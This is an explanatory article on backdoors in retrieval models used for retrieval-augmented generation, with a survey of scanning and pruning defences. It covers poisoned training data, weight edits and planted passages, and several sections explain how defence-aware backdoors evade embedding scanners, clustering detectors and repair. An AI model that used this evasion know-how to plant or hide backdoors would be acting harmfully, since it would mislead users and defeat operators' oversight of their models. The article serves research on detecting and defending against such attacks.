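# Backdoors built to survive scanning and repair of retrieval models

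## How a retrieval model comes to carry a backdoor

A retrieval model searches a large collection of texts for the few that are relevant to a query. Search engines use these models, and so do chatbots that look things up before answering. In such a chatbot, the retrieval model selects a few passages and a language model writes its answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Training a good retrieval model is expensive, so many operators download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Text encoders, the networks that make up a retriever, account for over 45% of all model downloads there, according to *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

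A downloaded retriever can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a style of writing. On other inputs the model works normally. The hidden behaviour is usually to return passages that an attacker chose, so a user whose question contains the trigger gets spam, false information, or instructions aimed at the language model that reads the results.

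### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Older search methods match keywords. BM25, the standard one, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, so it has trouble when they express the same idea in different words. A question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* shares few words with a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron". A dense retriever instead compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts. The network that produces them, called an encoder, is trained to place a question's embedding near those of the passages that answer it.

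The example used here is DPR, a model from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) that set a pattern many later retrievers follow. DPR has two encoders, both built on the language model BERT. One encodes the question q, the other the passage p, and each produces a vector of 768 numbers. The relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

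$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

The system does not compare the query with passages until that last step, so an operator can encode the whole collection in advance and store the vectors in an index. DPR's collection was English Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, the system encodes only the question and returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is small. Other systems use one encoder for both queries and documents, or score by cosine similarity, as *CamoDocs* (2026) describes. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity equals the inner product.

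The encoders learn by contrast. Each training example holds a question, one passage that answers it (the positive, p⁺) and n passages that do not (the negatives, p⁻). Training lowers this loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The fraction is the positive passage's share of the total exponentiated score. Suppose the positive passage scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0. The fraction is then about 0.67 and the loss about 0.41. If training raises the positive passage's score to 4, the fraction rises to 0.94 and the loss drops to 0.07. Minimizing the loss therefore moves a question towards its own passage and away from the others.

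The choice of negative passages matters a great deal for both accuracy and backdoors. Karpukhin's team used two kinds. In-batch negatives are the correct passages for the other B − 1 questions in a training batch of B questions. Using them takes almost no extra computation because their vectors already exist. Hard negatives are passages that BM25 ranks highly for a question although they do not contain the answer. The best version of DPR used both kinds. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it put a passage with the answer among the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. This measure, top-k accuracy, is a common benchmark for retrievers.

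The encoders can lower the loss by using any feature that distinguishes positives from negatives, whether or not it reflects meaning, and an attacker can supply such a feature.

### Two ways in, and usually two parts

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through its training data or its weights. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on image encoders, identifies both routes, which also apply to text models. The attacker can poison examples that someone else unknowingly uses to train the model, or edit the model's weights directly and upload the result.

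Dai and colleagues trained a small auxiliary network to compute a change to a retriever's weights that makes one chosen query bring up an attacker's instruction. They confined the change to a few directions in the space of weights to disturb other queries as little as possible. On BEIR, a widely used suite of retrieval benchmarks, the edited retriever differed from the original by less than 1%.

A retriever can return only what its collection contains, so an attacker who wants users to see particular text usually has to add that text to the collection as well as change the model. These attacks therefore usually combine a trigger in the query with a planted passage in the collection.

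Planted passages can do harm even without a backdoor. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised passages without changing the retriever. Fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions misled the retriever on more than 94% of questions about financial documents or from online forums. Such passages tend to read unnaturally. Dai's team measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a language model rates a text, and got 35 for normal text but 218 and 2,818 for passages from two methods that optimise the wording against the retriever. With a backdoor in the model, the planted passage can be fairly ordinary prose, and it stays out of the search results until the trigger appears.

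A backdoor can also work without a planted passage. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied agents that search several times before answering, and assumed an attacker who cannot add or edit documents. One backdoored retriever responded to the word "author" by ranking an existing passage about Pavia Cathedral in the top three. It did so in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. Another version moved useful evidence down the ranking and irrelevant passages up, which cut the agent's F1 score (a measure of word overlap between its answer and the correct one) by 19 to 31 points. Control of the collection matters partly because an attacker without it can spoil answers but cannot put new words in front of the user.

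### Grammar errors as a trigger

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest worked example of the two-part structure, in an attack on DPR. The trigger is ordinary grammar errors, which users make on their own. Long, Deng and colleagues took the errors from a corpus of essays by learners of English, with mistakes sorted into 27 types, including wrong articles, wrong verb forms and singulars in place of plurals.

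Long and colleagues began with the training data. In 20% of the training pairs, they inserted grammatical errors into both the question and the passage that answers it. Each question was still paired with a correct passage, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. But during training, the positive passage for a question with errors also had errors, while most of the negatives did not. Grammatical errors therefore helped distinguish positives from negatives, and the encoders learned to place questions with errors near passages with errors.

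The team then picked 10,000 of the collection's 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages (0.048%) at random and inserted errors into those too, to serve as the planted passages. In the paper's example, a correctly typed question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid brings up a passage about the Harry Potter series. The same question brings up an advertisement for a fringed skirt when "actor" is changed to "actors" and "in" to "during".

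Long and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of queries that return at least one planted passage in the top k results. The percentages below are their results for k = 5, with a mixture of in-batch and hard negatives in training.

| Question set | Accuracy of clean model, clean queries | Accuracy of backdoored model, clean queries | Planted passage in top five, clean queries | Planted passage in top five, triggered queries |
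|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33.48 | 34.06 | 1.46 | 52.22 |
| TriviaQA | 70.51 | 71.09 | 0.79 | 41.89 |
| Natural Questions | 68.50 | 67.37 | 0.53 | 18.92 |
| WebQuestions | 59.50 | 59.74 | 0.30 | 12.50 |
| CuratedTREC | 69.88 | 68.88 | 0.43 | 8.79 |

On SQuAD, more than half of the triggered queries returned a planted passage, compared with one in eight on WebQuestions and fewer than one in eleven on CuratedTREC. A system that reads further down the list of results is more likely to retrieve one. With k = 50, the rates ranged from 31% on CuratedTREC to 74% on SQuAD.

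Some of this might happen without any backdoor, since a clean encoder could also place clumsy questions near clumsy passages. In their main DPR experiments, Long and colleagues tested the clean model only on clean queries, so those results don't show whether it does. They did compare clean and backdoored models on triggered queries for a second retriever, Contriever. The clean model returned a planted passage in the top five for 1.56% of those queries, and the backdoored model did so for 8.86%. The backdoor therefore raised the rate nearly sixfold, but it remained well below the SQuAD figure.

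The choice of negatives affected the attack's success rate more than anything else the team varied. On WebQuestions, again measured in the top five results, the attack succeeded for 3.45% of triggered queries when training used only in-batch negatives, 12.50% with the mixture, and 59.94% with only hard negatives. Long and colleagues suspected that in-batch negatives were accidentally weakening the attack. A batch contains other poisoned passages, and when one of these serves as a negative for a question with errors, the loss trains the model to separate questions with errors from passages with errors. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text and don't have this effect. To test the idea, they took a smaller mixture, which gave a success rate of 10.33%, and barred poisoned passages from serving as negatives. The rate rose to 50.10%.

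This is a problem for anyone who trains retrievers, because hard negatives also raised the backdoored model's clean accuracy on the same question set from 51.13% to 59.74%. It is also a problem for anyone who downloads retrievers, because an attacker who uploads a finished model can choose the training recipe, while one who only poisons data has to accept the victim's. The strongest setting was less stealthy, since 14.47% of clean queries also retrieved a planted passage.

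When the team tested error types one at a time, wrong verb forms and substituted synonyms each succeeded about 20% of the time, but wrong prepositions only 2.22%. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each triggered query before the search was an effective counter, cutting the top-five rate from 6.59% to 0.10% in a smaller test collection. The team doubts that operators would do this in practice, since they would have to anticipate the attack and a paraphrase can change what the user meant. Paraphrasing removes grammar errors almost by definition, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove a trigger like the word "author".

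### Why a benchmark score cannot clear a model

An operator who downloads a retriever will probably test it on a benchmark first. As the table shows, backdoor training lowered accuracy on clean queries by at most 1.13 points and raised it slightly on three of the five question sets. Differences this small are weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor.

The version trained only on hard negatives returned planted passages for one clean query in seven, so its backdoor was poorly hidden. Yet its top-five accuracy on clean queries was 60.24%, slightly above the clean model's 59.50%, because top-k accuracy counts whether a correct passage is among the results and ignores what else is there. Long and colleagues propose a stricter version that counts a query only if the results include the correct passage and no planted one. On that measure, the same model drops to 54.08%. But the operator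 cannot compute it without knowing which passages are planted, and only the attacker knows that. A public benchmark also comes with its own collection of documents, and if the attacker's passages are not in it, even a triggered query cannot return them.

A rough calculation with figures from Xu and colleagues suggests that a large benchmark would not reveal the backdoor even if some of its questions contained the trigger by chance. The word "author" occurs in about 0.8% of the questions in TriviaQA. On questions of that kind, one of their backdoored retrievers lowered the agent's F1 by 15.8 points. Averaged over the whole benchmark, the loss is about 0.13 points. Backdoor training by itself moved the score on clean questions by up to 1.92 points in either direction, so a loss of 0.13 would be too small to notice.

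### Scanning, repair and backdoors built against them

If accuracy cannot show whether a model has a backdoor, an operator has to look for the backdoor itself. Scanning does this without changing the model. Researchers designed many of the best-known scanners for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger makes the model assign inputs to a class the attacker chose. A scanner can therefore take each class in turn and use optimisation to search for the smallest input change that would make the model assign every input to that class. This is called trigger inversion. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the scanner has probably found something close to the attacker's trigger.

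A retriever compares embeddings directly, so it has no classes for a scanner to go through. A defender can instead build a classifier on top of the suspect encoder and scan that, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed how this fails in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor in an image encoder, using a picture from a set of house numbers as the target. They then built three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which flags a model if its anomaly score is above 2. The classifier for house numbers scored 2.18 and was flagged, while those for everyday objects and traffic signs scored 1.23 and 1.49 and passed. The scan found the backdoor only when the classifier matched the attacker's target, which a defender would need to know in advance.

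The trigger did make the backdoored encoder's embeddings far more similar to one another. The average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24, and it rose to 0.99 when every image carried the trigger, so the encoder was mapping quite different pictures to nearly the same vector. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

Text makes the search harder still. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) points out that an image can change in tiny steps, which suits optimisation, whereas a text encoder takes discrete tokens. A retriever's backdoor also does not need a single target. Long and colleagues planted 10,000 unrelated passages, and it is far from obvious that the triggered queries in such an attack cluster as Feng's images did. Xu and colleagues adapted several older methods to retrieval, for instance by measuring how widely the returned documents scatter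 rather than the predicted classes. However, their adapted detectors separate suspicious queries from normal ones and do not determine whether the model itself has a backdoor.

Repair means changing a model's weights to remove a backdoor, whether or not a scan has found one. Pruning removes or resets suspected neurons. Clean fine-tuning continues training on data the defender believes is free of triggers. Distillation trains one model to match another's outputs on such data. Clean data are inputs with correct labels for a classifier and questions with correct passages for a retriever, so the methods carry over to retrievers fairly easily. Judging the outcome is harder, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether it still works. Xu and colleagues, who knew the trigger, fine-tuned a backdoored retriever on 27,500 clean pairs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that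 require several documents, the trigger still lowered the agent's F1 by 30 points, compared with 28 before the repair. Removing the smallest 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning did no better.

That backdoor survived although nobody had trained it to. It is an ordinary backdoor, for which the attacker trains the model only to produce the attacker's result on triggered inputs and behave normally on all others. For a defence-aware backdoor (many papers write "adaptive"), the attacker also trains the model to pass a particular check, often by adding a term to the loss that grows with whatever the check measures.

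Such a backdoor may hide any of three traces. The first is unusual embeddings, like the crowding that Feng and colleagues saw, which an attacker can penalise during training. Dai and colleagues similarly trained their weight editor to barely move the embedding of the chosen query. Xu and colleagues instead gave a finished model a short round of extra training, which weakened the signals that several detectors rely on while the malicious retrieval persisted. The second trace is a small group of neurons that respond to the trigger and do little else. Pruning depends on finding them, so the attacker has an incentive to spread the backdoor over neurons that ordinary retrieval also needs. The third is fragility under further training, since some backdoors fade as the model learns from clean data. To prevent this, an attacker can simulate the buyer's fine-tuning in advance and adjust the weights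 until the trigger still works afterwards.

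## Scanning the embeddings for traces of a trigger

Embedding scans look for crowding, the tendency of triggered inputs to get nearly the same vector even when the inputs are very different. The defender does not know the trigger, so the scan has to search for one.

### Searching for a small change with a large effect

Feng and colleagues built DECREE, a scanner for image encoders. It relies on the fact that a small patch can make many different pictures embed alike in a backdoored encoder, while a clean encoder requires a large change to the pictures. DECREE works on the encoder directly, without guessing the attacker's target.

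The search starts from a batch of N ordinary images and two sets of adjustable numbers, a pattern t and a mask m. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. DECREE puts the same patch on every image, encodes the results and computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs. It then looks for the smallest mask that keeps this average very high:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos\big(E(x_i'),E(x_j')\big) > 0.99$$

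Here E is the encoder, x′ᵢ is image i with the patch on it, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries. DECREE divides the size of the patch it finds by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1, which roughly means that a patch covering less than a tenth of the image can give all images the same embedding.

Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It detected 330 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two clean ones, taking 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. The defender needs some images for the search, but they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. The test favoured DECREE because every trigger was a fixed patch and, where the attacker's target was a picture, the team kept only encoders on which the attack worked at least 99% of the time. They report that DECREE may miss triggers that spread over the whole image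 and attacks that succeed less often.

All three misses came from attacks that targeted a set of captions. The attacker had tied the trigger to several sentences about the same thing, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", so the triggered images clustered less tightly. A retriever backdoor with several planted passages is more like this case than like a backdoor that targets one picture.

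The team also tested an attack designed to evade DECREE, adding a term to the backdoor's training loss that penalises similarity among triggered images. The smallest patch DECREE could find then grew to 0.14 of the maximum, and the encoder passed the scan. But the trigger's success on a downstream classifier fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The team attributes this drop to a conflict in training, which pulled every triggered image towards one target while pushing the same images apart. They tested only one encoder and one penalty strength, so the size of the drop may differ in other settings. The conflict is geometric and applies to text as well.

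DECREE itself works only on image encoders, and Feng and colleagues list text triggers among the things it does not handle.

### Adapting the search to text encoders

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 27 trillion three-token triggers, too many to try one by one. *Assimilation Matters* introduced AMDET, a scanner that instead searches over the vectors a text encoder uses to represent tokens. Unlike words, these vectors can be changed continuously, so AMDET inserts one free vector near the start of some 4,000 ordinary prompts and optimises it. The optimised vector need not correspond to any real word, so the scan can point to a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger.

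AMDET also differs from DECREE in measuring crowding among the tokens of a single input instead of across many inputs. An encoder produces an output vector for each token, and in a backdoored encoder these vectors become very similar when the trigger is present, with an average cosine of around 0.8. AMDET attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from the others. Most of the attention in a clean model goes to the marker that opens the text, but in a backdoored model it goes to the trigger, which outweighs the rest of the sentence.

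The optimisation seeks a vector that makes the tokens of each prompt alike, moves the prompt's embedding away from its normal position, and produces a different embedding in the suspect model than in a reference model. The defender has to assume that the reference model is clean. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model, the official release can serve as the reference.

The developers tested AMDET on 3,600 text encoders, half of them backdoored and half fine-tuned on clean data. All came from CLIP, LongCLIP or SigLIP, models that match pictures with texts. On average, AMDET detected 88.89% of the backdoored encoders, and 91.87% of those it flagged were backdoored. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 89.90%. A scan took five to six minutes.

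On SigLIP, AMDET flagged no clean encoders but missed a fifth of the backdoored ones. On CLIP, it caught about 91% of the backdoored encoders, but the published rates imply that it also flagged about 13% of the clean ones.

These false alarms occur because a model can contain a vector that acts as a trigger even if nobody planted one. The developers' search found such a vector in OpenAI's official CLIP, which has no planted backdoor as far as anyone knows. With this vector in the prompt, an image generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the other words were. The developers call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that mislead a model on almost any input.

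To filter such cases out, AMDET nudges the vector in various directions and records how the loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, but is uneven around a natural feature. AMDET therefore requires at least 80% of its curvature measurements to be positive, meaning that the surface bends upwards. In a separate test on CLIP, AMDET caught every backdoored encoder when this requirement was lowered to 60%, but only 63% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. Raising the requirement to 90% increased that share to 78%, but AMDET then missed a tenth of the backdoored encoders. No setting cleanly separated planted from natural triggers, so finding a trigger-like vector is some evidence of tampering but far from proof.

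AMDET held up well against the one defence-aware attack its developers tried. They trained backdoored encoders with a penalty on similarity among tokens, and the scan still caught 96% to 97% of them. However, the attack still worked at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests they probably did not try very hard to evade the scan. They also did not try to pass the curvature test or the comparison with the reference model.

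The need for that comparison may be the main obstacle to using AMDET on a retriever. When the developers left the comparison out, the scan found none of the backdoors. A retriever usually starts out as a general language model, and training for retrieval changes nearly all its embeddings, so the original language model would make a poor reference. The defender would probably need a clean retriever of the same family. AMDET also assumes a fixed trigger that sends every text to the same target, but the grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues has neither a fixed trigger nor a single target.

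### Moving triggered inputs in among the clean ones

Both scanners assume that triggered inputs stand out. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues set out to show that a backdoor can work even when triggered inputs don't stand out. Their attack, DRUPE, targets image encoders.

The starting point was BadEncoder, an older attack that needs only a few reference pictures of the class the attacker wants (three in these experiments). Training pulls the embedding of every triggered image towards those of the references. Because the same triggered image may move towards one reference and then another, the references also end up close together, and all these embeddings collapse into a small cluster well outside the region of ordinary images. In one BadEncoder model, the distance between triggered and clean embeddings was 14 times the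 distance between two random sets of clean embeddings.

DRUPE treats these as two problems. To bring the embeddings of triggered images in among the clean ones, it penalises the distance between the two sets. It measures this distance by projecting both sets onto many random lines and comparing how the points are spread along each. Training could lower this penalty by squeezing the clean embeddings together, but that would harm the encoder and still leave the triggered images outside the clean set. Tao and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings, so that squeezing them doesn't lower the penalty.

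To break up the cluster, DRUPE makes 50 cropped and recoloured variants of each reference picture and keeps their embeddings close to those a clean encoder would produce. It then pulls each triggered image towards the nearest variant only, and penalises similarity among triggered images. This penalty lowered attack success by 30 points when Feng and colleagues used it alone. It lowers it much less here because the triggered images can move towards many different variants.

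The table compares DRUPE with BadEncoder and the WB attack, which reduces the distance to the clean embeddings but does not address crowding. The first three columns of figures are averages over nine combinations of training and test data. The DECREE results come from ten encoders per attack.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average cosine among triggered images | Distance from clean embeddings | Encoders flagged by DECREE |
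|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.01% | 0.96 | 12.27 | 10 of 10 |
| WB attack | 95.44% | 0.96 | 2.17 | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 97.65% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0 of 10 |

Clean images in the DRUPE encoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, so triggered images were only slightly more alike than clean ones. The WB attack failed against DECREE because it left the embeddings of triggered images crowded together.

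Tao and colleagues then considered defenders who know how DRUPE works. One defender, knowing that the attacker used three reference pictures, sorts clean images into three clusters and runs DECREE on each. This classified 60% of the encoders correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Another checks whether clean images form tighter clusters than they would in a clean encoder. The clusters were hardly any tighter, with backdoored encoders averaging 0.112 on a common measure of cluster quality and clean ones 0.108.

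DECREE does better when more of the defender's images have triggered versions that land near the same reference. It caught two of ten backdoored encoders when such images made up 60% of the batch and nine when they made up 80%, so the trace still exists within each group. The authors argue that a defender is very unlikely to collect such a batch by luck. If a search needs 15 images from the same group and there are three groups, the chance is about (1/3)¹⁴, or two in ten million. This assumes that the defender draws images at random and does not replace any. A search that regrouped the images as it went, keeping those that responded alike to the current patch, might do much better, but the authors did not test one.

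An experiment on CLIP is the closest to retrieval. The encoder had to match triggered images with the text "a photo of a truck" by cosine similarity, much as a retriever matches a query with a passage. DRUPE succeeded for 91.37% of triggered images, and DECREE did not detect the backdoor. The average cosine similarity among triggered images was 0.73, compared with 0.75 among clean ones. Tao and colleagues expect the method to work on text encoders such as BERT, with synonyms or changes of style as the variants, but they left testing this to future work.

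### A code retriever whose planted snippets look ordinary

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents VenomRACG, an attack on a real retriever. The retriever is based on CodeBERT, a model trained on English and program code. It takes an English description and returns Python code, which a language model uses as a reference when it writes a program. The trigger is a common word in the query, such as "file", "given" or "get". Each of these words occurs in 6% to 8% of queries. The attacker plants ten snippets of vulnerable code in a collection of about 22,000. Each planted snippet contains a rare identifier, such as "obos", that marks it for the retriever.

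For every training description that contains the trigger word, the attacker renames one variable in the matching code to the marker. Li and colleagues pick the variable whose renaming changes the code's embedding most. The code's ordinary meaning then matches the description less closely, so the encoder learns to rely on the marker. With "file" as the trigger, this put a planted snippet in the top ten for 63.70% of triggered queries, compared with 28.20% when the renamed variable was close in meaning to the marker.

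To keep the snippets inconspicuous, the team chose markers that are rare in clean code but common in vulnerable code. They also planted snippets whose embeddings lay near the centres of clusters in the collection, among those of ordinary code.

A planted snippet reached the top five for 37% to 51% of triggered queries, depending on the word and on what the attacker knew. The paper's text describes the highest figure, 51.29% for the word "given", as a white-box result, meaning that the attacker can see the collection. The results table lists it under black-box, where the attacker has to guess from other public code. The table's white-box figure for "given" is 36.64%, and its best white-box figure for any of the three words is 50.04%. The black-box attack did better for two of the three words, even though knowing the collection should not make an attack weaker. Still, the attacker does not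 seem to need access to the collection to place a snippet in the top five about half the time.

On queries without the trigger word, the backdoored retrievers ranked the correct code slightly higher than the clean one did. The damage appeared in the code GPT-4o then wrote, which a language model judged vulnerable for 29% to 41% of triggered queries, compared with 18% when GPT-4o worked with the clean system.

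Li and colleagues tested two detectors that work on embeddings. Activation clustering sorts samples into clusters by their embeddings and looks for a cluster that stands apart from the rest. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags samples that lie unusually far along it. The table shows the share of planted snippets each detector caught for VenomRACG and two older attacks, DeadCode and BadCode.

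| Trigger word | Clustering, DeadCode | Clustering, BadCode | Clustering, VenomRACG | Spectral signatures, older attacks | Spectral signatures, VenomRACG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 91.11% | 82.22% | 65% | 2.22% to 4.44% | 0% |
| file | 95.36% | 78.02% | 55% | 3.72% to 6.81% | 0% |
| get | 60.68% | 71.52% | 75% | 6.19% to 14.86% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of VenomRACG's stealth than they seem, because spectral signatures hardly worked on the older attacks either. Clustering still caught more than half of VenomRACG's snippets, and for "get" it caught a larger share of them than of either older attack's. The paper describes this as evasion, but without false-alarm rates it is hard to tell whether VenomRACG evades clustering. A detector that flagged 65% of all code at random would also catch about 65% of the planted snippets.

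The comparison is also uneven in the number of planted snippets. Ten were too few for the detectors to work reliably, so the team planted more for the older attacks until those attacks succeeded about as often as VenomRACG. A larger group is easier to find, so some of VenomRACG's advantage may come from needing fewer snippets.

A third detector, KillBadCode, looks for unusual tokens in the code. It removed 55% to 70% of VenomRACG's snippets but never flagged a marker. It flagged only ordinary tokens, and it flagged the same ones in a collection with nothing planted in it, so the removal rate is misleading without a count of false alarms.

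A more basic problem for someone judging a downloaded model is that all three detectors, like those Xu and colleagues adapted, inspect data rather than the model. They can find planted snippets only among the samples they examine, and an operator who has only the released weights has no suspect samples to give them. Running the detectors on the live collection could turn up planted passages, which would be a good reason to distrust the retriever. Finding none would be little evidence that the weights are clean, since the attacker can add passages later.

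### Leaving the query where it was

The attacks so far use a trigger that works in many queries. DisarmRAG, the weight-editing attack by Dai and colleagues, aims at particular queries, and this lets it avoid crowding altogether. Besides drawing the chosen query and the attacker's instruction together, its loss includes a penalty on drift:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(1 - E_{\text{old}}(q_v)^\top E_{\text{new}}(q_v)\big) + \big(1 - E_{\text{old}}(q_n)^\top E_{\text{new}}(q_n)\big)$$

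Here q_v is the chosen query, q_n is a neighbouring query, and E_old and E_new are the encoder before and after the edit. For unit vectors, each bracket is zero if the query's embedding does not move and grows as it moves. The instruction's embedding has no such penalty, so most of the movement can happen there. Because the attacker wrote the instruction, nobody has a record of where its embedding should be.

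The team edited two versions of the retriever Contriever separately for each chosen query. The edited model returned the instruction in the top five for 96% to 100% of these queries. A scan for one change affecting all inputs would find nothing, because there is no shared trigger.

An edit covers only the queries the attacker chose for it, and its side effects grow with their number. On Natural Questions, editing Contriever for one query lowered ordinary retrieval scores by at most 1.13 points, while editing it for 25 lowered them by up to 3.61. On HotpotQA, the largest loss with 25 queries was 5.15 points. Some models lose more than others. GTE, another retriever, lost up to 3.54 points from an edit for a single query. An operator who has the original model could notice losses of this size on a benchmark, but could easily attribute them to ordinary fine-tuning.

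### How much crowding an attacker can avoid

A trigger that works across many queries always leaves some trace in the embeddings. If all triggered queries lie close to the same planted passage, they must also lie somewhat close to one another, and the minimum closeness is easy to calculate.

Take n triggered queries with embeddings q₁ to qₙ and one planted passage with embedding p, all of length one. Suppose every query has a cosine of at least c with the passage, where c is positive. The average of the query vectors, written q̄, then has an inner product of at least c with p. A vector is never shorter than its inner product with a vector of length one, so q̄ has a length of at least c. The squared length of q̄ is also the average cosine over all pairs of queries. Therefore:

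$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} q_i^\top q_j = \|\bar q\|^2 \ \ge\ (\bar q^\top p)^2 \ \ge\ c^2$$

The sum also pairs each query with itself. Leaving those pairs out lowers the bound by (1 − c²)/(n − 1), which is negligible for large n.

If c is 0.95, the triggered queries have an average cosine of at least 0.90, which would stand out in most encoders. If c is 0.62, the minimum is 0.38, which may look ordinary because clean images averaged about 0.31 in the DRUPE encoders and 0.75 in the CLIP experiment. Even 0.90 would not meet DECREE's threshold of 0.99, which the bound guarantees only when c is about 0.995 or more. A scanner for retrievers would need a lower threshold, which clean models would meet more often.

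A planted passage only has to score higher than the passages it displaces, so the required size of c depends on their scores. If genuine passages usually reach the top five with a cosine of about 0.6, then 0.62 will often be enough. If they usually score 0.9, the attacker has to exceed that, and the triggered queries will have an average cosine above 0.81 with one another. An operator can use ordinary queries to measure the cosine that a passage typically needs to enter the top results and the average cosine between queries. If the square of the first is well above the second, a backdoor with one universal target would have to cause visible crowding. Otherwise, the backdoor could pass even a perfect search for crowding.

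Retrievers that score by inner product, as DPR does, constrain the attacker less, because a passage with a long vector can outscore other passages even if its cosine similarity to the query is modest. But it would also score higher on many clean queries, which makes it easier to notice.

Planting several passages loosens the bound much further, because a triggered query then needs to be close to only one of them. Suppose ten passages attract equal shares of the triggered queries, each query has a cosine of 0.95 with its passage, and the queries in each group scatter evenly around that passage. If the passages are unrelated, with a cosine of zero between them, the average cosine among all triggered queries is 0.09, compared with 0.90 for a single passage. If the passages have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, which is perhaps more realistic, the average is 0.33. The attacker can lower it further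 by arranging the groups to point away from each other. With several passages, the overall average therefore has no useful minimum.

Within each group the average is still at least 0.90. But two triggered queries picked at random belong to the same group only one time in ten, so a defender who does not know the groups mostly compares queries from different ones. DECREE had the same problem with DRUPE's three reference pictures, and worked well only when at least 80% of the batch came from a single group.

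Extra passages also make the attack more effective. With "file" as the trigger and the collection visible to the attacker, Li and colleagues got a planted snippet into the top five for 12% of triggered queries with one snippet, 50% with ten and 83% with a hundred. The attacker therefore doesn't have to accept a lower success rate to hide the attack in the embeddings. Someone searching the collection might find the extra passages, but even a hundred snippets made up only 0.45% of it.

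## Pruning suspect neurons

A backdoor that leaves no visible trace in the embeddings is still encoded in the model's weights. Pruning is meant to remove it, usually by setting the weights of suspected neurons to zero. This works if the backdoor depends on a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger and do little else, because removing them barely affects performance on ordinary inputs.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a simple function to produce its activation. Researchers developed most pruning methods on image networks, where they cut channels, which are neurons that repeat the same computation across the whole image. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 such neurons. With relatively few neurons to decide on, the defender often needs only a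 few hundred clean images.

### Four signs of a backdoor neuron

The oldest sign of a suspect neuron is inactivity on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned that a network that can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor probably uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. They ran clean inputs through three backdoored models and recorded the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then they removed neurons, least active first, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%.

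The models recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, and their triggers were, respectively, a pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern and a sticky note. At first pruning changed nothing, because the least active neurons responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, the backdoor failed abruptly while accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot see when the backdoor fails, and so has to use the loss of accuracy to decide when to stop. By that stopping point, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. The full method follows pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, which reduced attack success to 2% for speech and 29% for signs.

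Wu and Wang (2021) instead looked for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their own weights in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. If a backdoor neuron stays near zero on clean inputs, enlarging its weights and bias can activate it without the trigger. Wu and Wang let each neuron's weights and bias change by a limited percentage and optimised the changes to increase the network's error as much as possible. Under the same limit, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a clean network did, and they assigned most of those images to the attacker's class.

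To turn this into a repair, Wu and Wang give each neuron a number m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solve the following problem (simplified here by leaving out the biases):

$$\min_{m}\ \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big]$$

L is the loss on clean data, w the weights, δ the worst-case relative change to each neuron, and ε the limit on that change, set to 0.4 in the main experiments. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the model accurate, the second favours shrinking neurons that would do damage if disturbed, and α sets the balance between them. The defender then cuts every neuron whose m ends below 0.2.

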